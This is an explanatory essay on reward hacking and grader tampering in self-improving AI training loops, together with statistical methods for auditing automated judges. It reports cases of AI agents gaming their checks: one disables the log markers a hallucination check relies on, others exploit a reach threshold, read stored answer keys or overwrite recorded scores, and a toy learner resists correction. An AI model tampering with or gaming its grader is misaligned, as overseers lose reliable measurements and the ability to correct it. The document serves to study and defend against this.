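Most programming problems don't come with a good set of tests, so a learner may have to write its own. It may then make the same mistake in the tests as in the program. For example, a learner that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year may write a program that counts 1900 as one and a test that expects this result. That test would pass the faulty program and fail a correct one.

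A short calculation shows when self-written tests are good enough to choose between programs. Let u be the share of tests whose expected output is right, s the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and t the chance that it passes a wrong one. Assume that a correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one. It then passes a share u of the tests, while a wrong program passes us + (1 − u)t on average. The correct program's lead is

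u(1 − s) − (1 − u)t.

Suppose a correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one. If 80% of the tests are right, and a wrong program passes half of the right tests and 30% of the wrong ones, the correct program passes 80% of all tests and the wrong program passes 46%. With enough tests, the correct program almost always scores higher. If only 40% of the tests are right and the wrong program passes half of either kind, the correct program passes 40% and the wrong program passes 50%, so adding tests makes the wrong program more likely to score higher. Using one model as both programmer and tester is risky because it can make the same mistakes in both roles, which lets wrong programs pass more of the wrong tests.

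Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) derive this condition in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* and use it to design a training method, CURE. One model writes several programs and several tests for each problem, and the harness runs every program on every test. The training problems come with reliable tests from outside the loop, but they don't need reference solutions. The outside tests determine which programs are correct and set the reward for writing programs.

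The reward for writing tests depends on the same outside verdicts. The model earns more for each wrong program its test catches, provided every correct program passes, and loses reward if the test fails a correct program while passing wrong ones. A test that accepts every program earns nothing. Without the outside tests, the model could earn full reward by writing tests so weak that all its programs passed.

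The researchers report that accuracy on programming problems rose by 5.3% for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters built on Qwen2.5-Instruct. Accuracy rose by 9.0% when the model wrote several programs and used its own tests to choose one. The larger gain suggests that the tests had become more useful. The researchers also found that a trained tester could supply the reward for training other models. When it does, outside tests no longer correct the tester's errors, so a developer should measure u, s and t again on the new problems, especially if they are harder.

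### A correct proof of the right theorem

A formal proof checker gives the strongest guarantee in the table. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a precise language, and the checker confirms that every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps, so a persuasive but invalid argument fails. The harness must also confirm that the proof adds no axioms and leaves no gaps, since the software usually allows both in unfinished proofs. After that, almost all the remaining risk is in the statement of the theorem.

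The invariant subspace problem shows how much depends on the exact statement being proved. The question is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. A Hilbert space is a space of vectors with lengths and angles, and "nontrivial" excludes the zero subspace and the whole space. Proving that the answer is no requires a counterexample, an operator that maps no such subspace into itself.

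The formal theorem for that answer must therefore state that such a space has a bounded operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Small changes to that statement can have very different effects.

| Change to the statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| Leave out "infinite-dimensional" | The theorem becomes trivial, because a one-dimensional space has no nontrivial subspaces |
| Replace "Hilbert" with "Banach", a broader class of spaces | The theorem becomes one that Per Enflo and Charles Read had already proved by the 1980s |
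| Leave out "separable" | Nothing is lost, because any counterexample must be separable |

A checker would accept a valid proof of any of these versions, and only a reader who knows the subject can tell which ones settle the problem. For a famous question, this is manageable because the statement is short and many mathematicians can compare it and its definitions with the original.

A training loop may use a language model to translate many thousands of theorems from ordinary mathematical prose into formal statements. Suppose 10% of the translations make the theorem trivial, and the learner can prove all of those but only 5% of the faithful ones. Out of 100 theorems, it proves 10 trivial ones and, on average, 4.5 faithful ones, so about 69% of the accepted proofs are of the wrong theorem, even though every proof is correct. A reviewer with limited time should therefore sample from the theorems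 the learner has proved, where bad translations are concentrated, instead of from the whole collection.

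## Deciding who may change the grader

A coding agent that improves itself by rewriting its own code can often also edit the program that grades it, so an operator has to decide who may change the grader. One option is to lock the grader so that only people can edit it. Another is to leave it editable by the agent, which takes the least effort. The third is to let the grader improve alongside the agent, with a rule for when a new version replaces the old one.

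### Why changing the record pays

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) works out when a learner gains by tampering. The learner plans ahead to maximise the total reward it will record. The reward recorded at time t is R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ is the reward function's current settings. The designer wants the learner to maximise R(Sₜ; Θ\*), which uses the intended settings Θ\*. If the learner's actions can affect Θₜ, it can raise its future reward either by improving the world or by changing the settings.

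In the paper's example, the learner pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. At each step, every diamond there should add 1 point and every rock should subtract 1, but the program starts with the two values reversed. Visiting the user corrects both values. Two special tiles each flip one value when the learner stands on them.

Suppose the grid holds one diamond and two rocks. A learner that visits the user and delivers only the diamond has a recorded reward of 1 per step. A learner that avoids the user and delivers only the rocks has a recorded reward of 2. A learner that flips the diamond's value and delivers everything has a recorded reward of 3, although its true score is 1 − 2 = −1. The intended behaviour therefore has the lowest recorded reward of the three.

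Everitt and colleagues' first remedy is to have the learner judge plans by the current settings. At time k, the learner maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) over future steps, so changing the settings later adds nothing to a plan's value. The learner's behaviour still depends on how it treats its own future decisions.

| How the learner plans | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will record | Sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
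| Uses the present settings, and expects new settings to change its later actions | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Uses the present settings, and ignores that effect | Leaves the tiles alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's corrections as evidence of the intended settings | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then pursues the right goal |

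The learner in the second row never tampers with the tiles, but it resists a legitimate correction, so a mistaken grader stays in place. Resisting changes can be useful if accidental ones are the main danger. If people expect to correct the grader, the learner in the third row is safer.

Both versions assume that the settings have no direct effect on the world and that the reward depends only on the world's state. The second row also assumes that the settings give no information about how the world will behave. These assumptions can fail. For example, if others can see the learner's objective, the learner may gain by changing it to look more cooperative. The fourth row depends on a correct model of how people give corrections. Without one, the learner may dismiss a valid correction.

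Even when the assumptions hold, the learner may corrupt the data that the reward function reads, a problem that needs a separate remedy. It may also exploit the grader's existing errors, though Everitt and colleagues deliberately do not count this as tampering.

When a loop selects new versions of an agent by score, tampering doesn't require any planning, as with EURISKO. If each version runs its own copy of the scoring code, a version with an edit that inflates its score gets selected. Scoring every new version with an untouched copy of the old grader is the practical counterpart of judging plans by the present settings.

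### Rating an action the learner did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) describes a training method that removes the learner's incentive to tamper with feedback, even when the learner can influence it. At each step, the learner draws two actions separately from its current policy. It carries out one, asks for a rating of the other, and updates only on the rated action.

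Let A(q) be the honest rating of the queried action q, and let c(a) be the distortion caused by a, the action the learner carried out. The recorded rating is A(q) + c(a). Because the learner draws a and q independently, the average distortion is the same for every queried action, so on average it does not change how their ratings compare.

Suppose honest work deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the rating the harness records at that step. The learner currently chooses each action half the time, so the recorded ratings are too high by 5 on average.

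| Action rated | Recorded rating if the learner also carried it out | Average recorded rating with separate actions |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 6 |
| Tamper | 10 | 5 |

Ordinary training favours tampering over work by 9 points. With separate actions, training favours work over tampering by 1 point, the same margin as honest ratings would give. By contrast, a detector that penalises tampering leaves the incentive in place wherever the detector has a loophole.

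The method fails if the distortion depends on which action the learner asks about. If tampering installs a program that rates tampering 10 and work 0, the average ratings become 5 for tampering and 0.5 for work. The person must also be able to judge an action without seeing its results. That may be feasible for "delete the test file" but is much harder for a subtle change to a large program.

### A measurement the agent could disable

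Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that edits its own code, tests each new version and keeps the working versions in an archive. Over 80 rounds, its success rate on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark the run had not used, the best agent solved 28.9% of tasks, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The agent could not edit the archive or the rule for choosing which versions to build on.

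The goal of a side experiment was to stop the underlying language model from inventing tool use. The model sometimes wrote that it had run a program, and even wrote out the program's output, without running anything. The harness scored each agent from 0 to 2, using markers in the activity log to detect invented calls.

Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 by making real progress on the problem. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two edits by disabling the markers the check relied on, which it had been explicitly told not to do. The problem remained, but the check could no longer detect it.

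The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agent, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when they left the code visible. Hiding the code was not enough, because the agent's own code wrote the markers. A grader is vulnerable to cheating if the learner controls any of the evidence used for grading. The harness should therefore record tool use from outside the agent's code, so that the agent can trigger a log entry but cannot remove one.

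### How often self-improving agents alter their harness

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) searched the published records of five systems for edits of this kind. They classify each problem first by the part of the harness where it occurs. The recording example below comes from their paper, and the other examples are illustrative.

| Part of the harness | What it does | Example of a problem |
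|---|---|---|
| Execution | Runs a version of the agent | Giving the new version extra attempts |
| Evaluation | Turns results into scores | Counting crashed tasks as solved |
| Selection | Decides which versions to keep | Comparing one version's best run with another's average |
| Recording | Stores scores and decisions | Overwriting the accuracy with 1.0 before saving it |
| Propagation | Passes material to later rounds | Storing test answers in the agent's memory |

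The second axis is which of seven obligations the edit breaks: measurements must support the conclusions drawn from them, records must match events, edits must follow required procedures, actions must stay within permissions, protected files must remain intact, results must be attributed to the right source, and nothing required may be missing. Neither axis depends on intent, so an accidental bug can count as tampering.

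Real edits have no verified labels, so the researchers first tested their auditors on planted edits. A language model inserted these in pairs into genuine code changes. Both edits in a pair were in the same place and had the same apparent purpose, but only one broke an obligation. Recall is the share of planted tampering that an auditor located, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless planted edits that it flagged.

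| Auditor | Recall | False positive rate | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

Recall alone is misleading. The trained Qwen model, for example, flagged harmless edits almost as often as harmful ones. Wang and colleagues chose Luna for the main audit because it was cheap and reasonably accurate. It cost less than half a cent per sample in the test, which covered 1,801 samples.

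| System audited | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

ScientistOne does not rewrite its own harness, but its agents edit their workspaces and the shared configuration.

These percentages show how often Luna reported a problem, and the true rates of tampering may differ considerably. Luna's false positive rate applies to single edits, and one iteration can contain many. If an iteration had three harmless edits as suspicious as the planted ones, and Luna's errors were independent, it would flag at least one of them 18% of the time, or 48% of the time with ten such edits. False alarms alone could therefore account for AFlow's rate, and systems that make larger changes will tend to have higher rates.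 However, Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, which would make the reported rates too low. False alarms are also probably less common in real use, where most harmless edits probably look less suspicious than ones designed to resemble tampering. The researchers also inspected a sample of Luna's verdicts by hand.

The breakdown by type is even less certain, because Luna found and correctly classified only 40% of the planted tampering on the first axis and 46% on the second. According to its labels, 59% of the problems in HyperAgents were in evaluation, while recording problems were prominent in the Darwin Gödel Machine. An operator could use this breakdown to decide where to look first, but should still check the other parts.

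In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten iterations were still in the ancestry of the final best agent after 80 to 100 iterations. These final agents carried an average of 5.2 and 3.5 findings respectively, compared with 0.3 for AFlow. Every descendant of a version with a false score inherits the fault, and its records may be false too. A careful human review of the first few accepted changes is therefore more useful than the same review at the end.

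### A grader that only people could change

Locking the grader prevents the learner from editing it, but the grader's errors stay until someone notices and repairs them. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes how much work that can take. Coding agents wrote and revised the software of a simulated kitchen robot over 123 rounds. The agents could write skills and install new perception or planning models. People could repair the tests, memory and task feedback, but they could not write skills.

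The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which took about fifteen steps. The agents made 847 proposals, and 57 changes to the skills passed every test. The robot still failed all 486 completed attempts at the fridge task and all 256 attempts at a cabinet task. It succeeded in 14 of 230 attempts at placing an object in a sink, but an earlier step had failed in 9 of those successes, and many of the successes were lucky drops.

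One test counted an object as within reach if it was inside a sphere with a radius of 0.85 m around the base of the arm. The robot learned to park with the object exactly at the edge of the sphere. The records contain 276 successes between 0.849 and 0.850 m, but the arm could not reach the object in the grasps that followed. The agents had not changed the grader, so this was exploitation and not tampering. Results clustered right at a threshold are an easy warning sign to look for.

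The agents also had false information about the robot. The robot's description omitted the torso lift, which it needed to reach the top shelf, and gave the base's speed as 0.0016 m per step when the measured speed was 0.037. The agents complained 34 times that they lacked details of the robot's controls.

The locked memory caused another failure. When an agent decided that it needed a new model, it could file a research request. The harness treated 88 proposals containing such requests as finished code, tested them, found that they did not move the robot and stored them as failed attempts, although nobody had tried the ideas. Agents later declined to work on one problem 15 times because the history showed that the request was already on file. People fixed this by recording whether each idea had been tested and rejected, could not be tested, had failed because of the equipment, was waiting,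 or had never run. Only being tested and rejected now counts against an idea.

Some of the acceptance tests were too coarse to detect progress. One required a change to fix 60% of the recorded failures of a given kind, but there were usually only one or two recordings, so a change that fixed one of two scored 50% and failed. Other tests were too lenient. They accepted 22 changes that had neither won nor lost a comparison on new scenes. When people repeated 36 comparisons in which the old and new skills had produced different results, 16 gave a different result the second time.

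People made 113 repairs to the harness, about two for every accepted change. Some led directly to progress. At first, the robot pointed confidently at lookalikes when the condiments were out of view, and the agents kept adjusting how it ranked them. After people changed the feedback to report that the target was not visible, an agent requested a model for choosing camera viewpoints, fixed a bug in it and built a search skill. By round 16, the robot searched when it could not see its target.

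The lock does not explain why the fridge task failed. The robot's perception models could find shelves but not reliably identify the top one, and most attempts ended before the robot used the later skills. In each of the last 21 rounds, three of the four fridge scenes failed at finding the shelf. Wang reports one long run without a comparison group, so we can't tell whether agents with access to the harness would have done better. The run does show that a locked grader needs regular maintenance.

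When an agent declined to change a skill and explained why, the explanation frequently identified a real bug in the harness. An operator can benefit from this without letting agents change the grader, by giving them a way to report suspected grading errors and having a person read the reports.

### A grader that improves with the learner

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let agents develop new evaluators but kept control over when one takes effect. An evaluator here is a learned grader, such as a program that reviews code or marks proofs. The search runs in periods called epochs, and each epoch goes through the same steps:

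1. The harness freezes one evaluator, which grades every agent for the whole epoch.
2. Agents meanwhile produce possible replacements, which the harness tests on examples with outside labels, such as human grades or known test results.
3. At the end of the epoch, a replacement takes over only if it scores higher on those examples than the current evaluator. A tie keeps the current one.
4. After a replacement, the harness deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps scores from other sources, such as executable tests.

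To guard against lucky results, step 3 uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy. For S correct verdicts and F wrong ones, the estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which describes the plausible values of the true accuracy. An evaluator that is right on 8 of 10 examples gets 0.53, while one that is right on 75 of 100 gets 0.67 despite its lower raw score.

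Suppose that every estimate is within η of the evaluator's true accuracy, Q. The new evaluator has the higher estimate, so

Q(new) ≥ estimate(new) − η ≥ estimate(old) − η ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

If each estimate is accurate to within 3 percentage points, a replacement grader can be at most 6 points less accurate than its predecessor. This guarantee covers accuracy on the labelled examples but not on new kinds of output that the learner develops later.

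The checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on evaluations, because deleting old scores more often could require too much regrading. Even if every checkpoint required regrading all earlier work, the total would stay below twice the evaluation budget. For a budget of 12,288 evaluations, that is under 25,000 regradings, compared with about 75 million if the harness regraded everything after each evaluation.

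The benefit of replacing an evaluator is clearest where a fixed one stopped being informative. In one experiment on writing scientific papers, an unchanging reviewer eventually accepted all 75 validation papers, so it could no longer distinguish better writers from worse ones. It agreed with human decisions on 78% of the labelled papers, compared with 91% to 95% for reviewers in the runs that allowed replacements. These accuracies are somewhat inflated because the harness had also used the labelled papers to choose the reviewers. Keeping outdated scores was also harmful, because replacements stopped as old evidence accumulated.

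The gains were small on programming tasks, where executable tests were available and a learned code reviewer gave every solution an additional score. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the resulting agent solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for a similar search with fixed evaluation. That difference could easily be chance. On Polyglot, the agent solved 119 of 166 tasks (71.7%), compared with 116 (69.9%), though the search with a changing reviewer used fewer tokens.

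The writing results look larger but rest on weaker evidence. Four language-model reviewers judged 100 papers by each writer, after searches of similar cost.

| Reviewer | Papers accepted, writer from the fixed search | Papers accepted, writer from the changing search |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana prompt | 1% | 2% |
| DGM-H | 12% | 43% |
| HGM-H | 64% | 81% |
| The changing search's own reviewer | 10% | 29% |
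| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% |

All four reviewers accepted more papers from the second writer, so the improvement extends beyond the reviewer that guided it. However, their acceptance rates for the same papers ranged from 2% to 81%, and no human reviewed them. As with the panels of judges in an earlier section, all four could have been responding to the same superficial features.

Iacob and colleagues also tried to make reviewers stricter towards machine-written papers, which the fixed search's reviewer accepted 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. Each time a reviewer was replaced, the harness kept the generated papers it had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of generated ones. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, against 88% for the fixed search's reviewer. The similar acceptance rates do not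 prove that it judges generated papers correctly, because those papers had no outside labels. The reward treats them all as bad, so it would also penalise a reviewer for accepting a good one.

On mathematical proofs, the best new prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the fixed search and 4.07 for a human-designed system. Without the grader that developed alongside it, the prover averaged 4.03, just below the human-designed system's 4.08. These differences are small, given standard errors of about 0.4 on the full averages. In a separate comparison on 548 proofs graded by people, the full method's grader agreed with the human grade 67.3% of the time. The figure was 65.7% for a search in which graders also evolved but a fixed grader did the scoring.

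### Permissions for each part

The learner in the Red Queen Gödel Machine never had free access to the current grader. People fixed the outside labels and the replacement rule, and the code-editing agents never saw the results used for selection. An operator can likewise set access separately for each part of a harness.

| Part | Access for the learner |
|---|---|
| Its own code, prompts and skills | Read and change |
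| Logs that the grader reads | Create entries through an outside recorder, but not edit or delete them |
| The grader in use and its stored scores | No changes |
| A possible replacement grader | Propose one for testing |
| Outside labels and the replacement rule | No access |
| Reports of suspected grading errors | Write them for a person to read |

This arrangement requires outside labels and people with time to read the reports. Without those labels, replacing the grader automatically has no sound basis, so a person has to approve each change.

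People can also make a locked grader worse when they repair it. Wang proposes running the old and new versions on the stored attempts and examining every case in which the decision changes. In the kitchen study, comparing the original reachability test with a corrected one should have flagged the 276 attempts at the edge of the sphere. Wang has not yet tested the procedure, but it needs no new robot trials as long as the harness has kept the evidence behind each decision.

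## Measuring the error in self-assigned labels

A loop's own records can't show how often its labels are wrong, so someone has to check a sample of attempts by other means. An audit of this kind has six steps:

1. Write down what counts as true success, in enough detail that two people would usually agree.
2. Draw one random sample from the attempts the grader accepted this round and another from those it rejected.
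3. Have people grade both samples without seeing the grader's verdicts, or compare them with an outside answer key.
4. Calculate the share of wrong labels in each sample, and sort the errors by type of failure.
5. Repeat with new attempts in every round.
6. Compare the result with a limit chosen before the audit, and act if the labels are worse.

The definition of success should describe the outcome, not the evidence the grader uses. "The peg stays in the socket when pulled" is better than "the final image shows the peg in the socket", because people who work from the same image as the grader will miss whatever the image hides. People should also judge success without seeing the grader's verdict, which can sway them. An automated verifier's reasoning swayed Rosset and colleagues' annotators, and although it may have improved their verdicts, a grader's output can also lead people to repeat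 its mistakes.

### How many attempts to check

Suppose people check 400 accepted attempts and find that 60 of them failed. The wrong share, e, is 15%, and for a random sample of n attempts the 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n),

which is 3.5 percentage points here. Halving the margin would take four times as many labels. Very small samples can be falsely reassuring: if people check 30 attempts and find no errors, the true share could still be almost 10%.

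The false positive rate is the share of all failed attempts that were accepted, which differs from the share of accepted attempts that failed. To calculate the false positive rate, the auditor needs the rejected attempts as well as the accepted ones. In this invented round, the learner made 10,000 attempts.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in the round | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Attempts audited | 400 | 100 |
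| Wrong labels found | 60 | 10 |
| Estimated true successes | 6,800 | 200 |
| Estimated true failures | 1,200 | 1,800 |

The learner succeeded in about 7,000 attempts (70%, plus or minus 3 points). The grader accepted 1,200 of the 3,000 failures, a false positive rate of 40%, and rejected about 3% of the successes.

A first audit can also indicate which loops are at greater risk of inflated scores. Zhou multiplied the judge's initial false positive rate by the learner's failure rate and reports that ranking the experiments by this product matched their ranking by how much the judge's scores later inflated. The product is 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12 in the round above, compared with about 0.51 for the maths learner whose pass rate rose to 0.94. It does not predict the size of the gap.

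Auditing once is not enough, because error rates can change quickly. In the three Gemma runs from Zhou where the pass rate inflated, the false positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82 in two rounds. Repeated audits also raise false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of one, twenty independent checks have a 64% chance of raising at least one, so a second sample is worth taking before an expensive response.

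The limit also needs to allow for the margin. An operator who wants to be reasonably sure that no more than 10% of accepted attempts are wrong can let training continue only if an audit of 400 finds 29 errors or fewer, because at 30 the upper end of the interval passes 10%. Separate limits for serious types of failure are also useful. For each type, Guan and colleagues advise reporting both the number of accepted failures per attempt and the share of failures that were accepted.

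### Correcting the pass rate

Auditing every round costs money, so it is tempting to measure the grader's error rates once and correct all later pass rates by arithmetic. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of successes that the grader accepts, or 1 − FNR. The formula for the pass rate from the first section then becomes

p = a·TPR + (1 − a)FPR = FPR + a(TPR − FPR),

and solving for the true success rate gives

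a = (p − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language-model judges. The paper simulated a judge that accepted 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw pass rate nearly always missed it, except at a few values of the true accuracy.

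The correction still works if the learner's success rate changes, as long as TPR and FPR stay the same. Training against the grader can change them. Zhou's judge began with a TPR of 0.964 and an FPR of 0.651, and after training, the rates in one run were 0.965 and 0.906.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.716 | 0.938 |
| Accuracy corrected with the initial error rates | 21% | 92% |
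| Accuracy corrected with the later error rates | – | 54% |
| True accuracy | 21% | 20% |

Correcting with the old rates makes a learner that has made no progress appear to have improved from 21% to 92%. An operator would be better off using the raw pass rate, because it doesn't look as if someone has checked it.

Measuring the error rates again after training barely helps either. By then, TPR and FPR were so close that the pass rate could change by only 6 points as accuracy went from 0 to 100%, so the correction multiplies any error in the pass rate by about 17. The later error rates come from one run, while the pass rate is an average over three. The resulting mismatch of about 2 points is enough to produce an accuracy estimate of 54% when the true figure is 20%.

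The denominator, TPR − FPR, is Youden's index (J). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting J with every corrected score, because the variance of the correction grows as 1/J². The paper also tests what happens when two models share one set of error rates, as they do when an operator uses an old audit to compare early and late versions of a learner. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. The judge was much worse at spotting Gemma's errors, with a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. When the rates were measured separately for each model, the interval included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

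A shared correction can misstate the gap between two models even when J is similar for both. On maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and Fiedler could not rule out that the judge was equally good on both. The shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

### Prediction-powered inference

A better use of the same audit is to correct the average label directly, without estimating TPR and FPR. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe the general method, which for a success rate is

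estimate = average self-assigned label over all attempts + average of (true label − self-assigned label) over audited attempts.

Suppose a loop labels 90% of 10,000 attempts as successes, and people audit a random 300. For each audited attempt, they subtract the loop's label from their own, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. They find 57 false positives, which each give −1, and 3 false negatives, which each give +1. The average difference is −54/300, or −18 percentage points, so the estimated true success rate is 72%.

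With n audits and N self-labelled attempts, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(variance of the differences/n + variance of the self-assigned labels/N).

The margin of error comes to 4.7 points. The audits alone would also have given 72%, with a margin of 5.1 points, so the 10,000 self-assigned labels added very little. Labelling another 10,000 attempts automatically would not help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 300 audits.

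How much the self-assigned labels add depends on ρ, their correlation with the true labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the number of human labels that a combined estimate is worth:

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)).

In the example ρ² is 0.21, so the 300 audits give about the same precision as 378 audits alone would. With a ρ² of 0.4 they would match 490, and with 0.6, 718. Based on simulations, Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and considers one below about 0.2 not worth using. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each version being compared, and no fewer than 15.

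Poor self-assigned labels can make the basic estimate less precise than the audits alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving these labels less weight when they carry little information. In the example, the best weight would narrow the margin from 4.7 to 4.5 points. The next table applies the methods to Zhou's judge, assuming 400 fresh audits and a very large number of self-labelled answers.

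| Method | Margin before training | Margin after training |
|---|---|---|
| Count the audited answers only | ±4 points | ±4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, unweighted | ±5 points | ±5 points |
| Correction using TPR and FPR | ±14 points | ±45 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the correction in large samples. But for a judge this bad, the best estimate does not use the judge's labels at all.

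Many judges may fall into that category. When Lee and colleagues tested seven language models as judges of chatbot conversations, none was accurate enough for the correction to give a better estimate than a direct count from the same number of human labels. For a judge with equal error rates on right and wrong answers, their condition for the correction to do better requires a J of at least 0.71 when half the answers are right, and 0.78 when a fifth are. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on an easier benchmark.

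An automatic judge can still be useful when people can label only a few attempts. In a synthetic example by Arawjo, a new writing style improved an assistant's feedback by about 1.5 points out of 25 but made it shorter, and the judge gave longer answers higher scores. Over 60 items, the judge's scores showed no improvement. Adding fifteen human labels for each version raised the estimated gain to 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The judge had appeared to agree very well with people, so checking agreement alone would have missed the error.

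The audited attempts must come from the same round as the labels they are used to correct. Zhou's judge initially overstated accuracy by 51 points. Subtracting that difference from the later pass rate would give 43%, which is closer to the true accuracy than 92% but still more than double it.

### Checking doubtful attempts more often

A random sample may contain few of the cases where the grader is most likely to be wrong. The auditor can sample these cases more heavily, provided that every attempt has a known, non-zero chance of selection and the error estimate weights each group by its share of all attempts.

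For instance, suppose 5% of accepted attempts have scores close to the cut-off, and people audit 200 of these and 200 of the rest. They find 80 errors in the first group and 4 in the second. The raw total, 84 out of 400, suggests that 21% are wrong, but the weighted figure is

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.9%.

The margin on the overall error rate is 1.9 points, the same as for a simple random sample of 400. The estimate for the doubtful group is more precise, at 40% plus or minus 7 points. A simple random sample would have contained about 20 doubtful attempts, giving a margin of more than 20 points for that group. If only the overall rate matters, a sample with fewer doubtful attempts is better. About 60 doubtful attempts and 340 others would reduce the overall margin to 1.5 points.

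A grader can be confidently wrong, so attempts physically close to the boundary between success and failure deserve extra checks, as do those with scores near the cut-off. An example is a robot holding a cube just above the tray floor. Guan and colleagues tested their judges on staged failures before any training. In one setting, the judge rejected them all, so they recorded it as having no blind spot. But in every staged failure there that had the robot holding the cube over the tray (a "hover"), the cube was above the rim. When the robot trained on that judge's verdicts, hovers made up 81% of the failures the judge accepted, and many were below the rim. A sample of the robot's own attempts would have included these lower hovers.

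Where closeness is harder to define, a second model can flag doubtful cases. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same winner as people in 68% of chatbot comparisons, and the researchers trained classifiers to predict from the text which choices would match. An auditor could use such predictions to decide where to check more labels.

When people choose which attempts to audit next after seeing the first results, the simple formulas no longer automatically apply, because the selection depends on the errors already found. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists several newer methods that account for this. An operator without a statistician can avoid the problem by fixing the sampling plan at the start of each round.

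### Planting cases with known outcomes

Random audits are slow to reveal a broken grader because people have to grade each attempt first. The harness can give an immediate warning by mixing in attempts whose true outcome is already known and recording how the grader labels them. If the grader usually accepts 5 of 50 known failures and suddenly accepts 15, something has probably changed in the grader, its instructions or the data it receives.

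*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a fault that such cases could have exposed. One language model, the judge, rated software projects from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. The second model replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then produced no readable ratings, and the harness silently filled in a 3 for every project. Because 3 was close to the average reference score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the harness accepted the placeholder as an improvement. A few planted projects with known ratings of 1 and 5 would all have received a 3.

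Wahi also planted cases that no honest agent can pass. Some agents had found stored answer keys and scored 100% when their real ability was 68%. Storing a deliberately wrong answer to a few questions can catch this, since an agent that gives those exact answers has probably read the key. The paper is a field report on Wahi's own systems with no comparison group, so it shows that these failures happen but not how much the planted cases reduce them.

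Planted cases can't replace random audits. If the learner finds new ways to fool an unchanged grader, the grader's false positive rate on new attempts rises while its results on the old planted failures stay the same. Zhou's frozen judge would have passed a test on planted failures in every round. The operator can keep the set useful by adding the false positives found in each audit, while keeping the original cases to detect changes in the grader.

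### Errors in the human labels

Human auditors also make mistakes, and their mistakes matter most when the grader is accurate. Suppose only 2% of accepted attempts actually failed, and the auditors catch all of those but wrongly reject 3% of the real successes. The measured error rate will be 4.9%, and about three fifths of the reported errors will be the auditors' own.

A second person should therefore regrade the attempts where the auditor and the grader disagree, and a random sample of those where they agree. Rechecking only the disagreements would remove the auditor's false alarms but leave every failure that both had accepted. If the second person changes many verdicts in the sample of agreements, the first round of human labels needs redoing.

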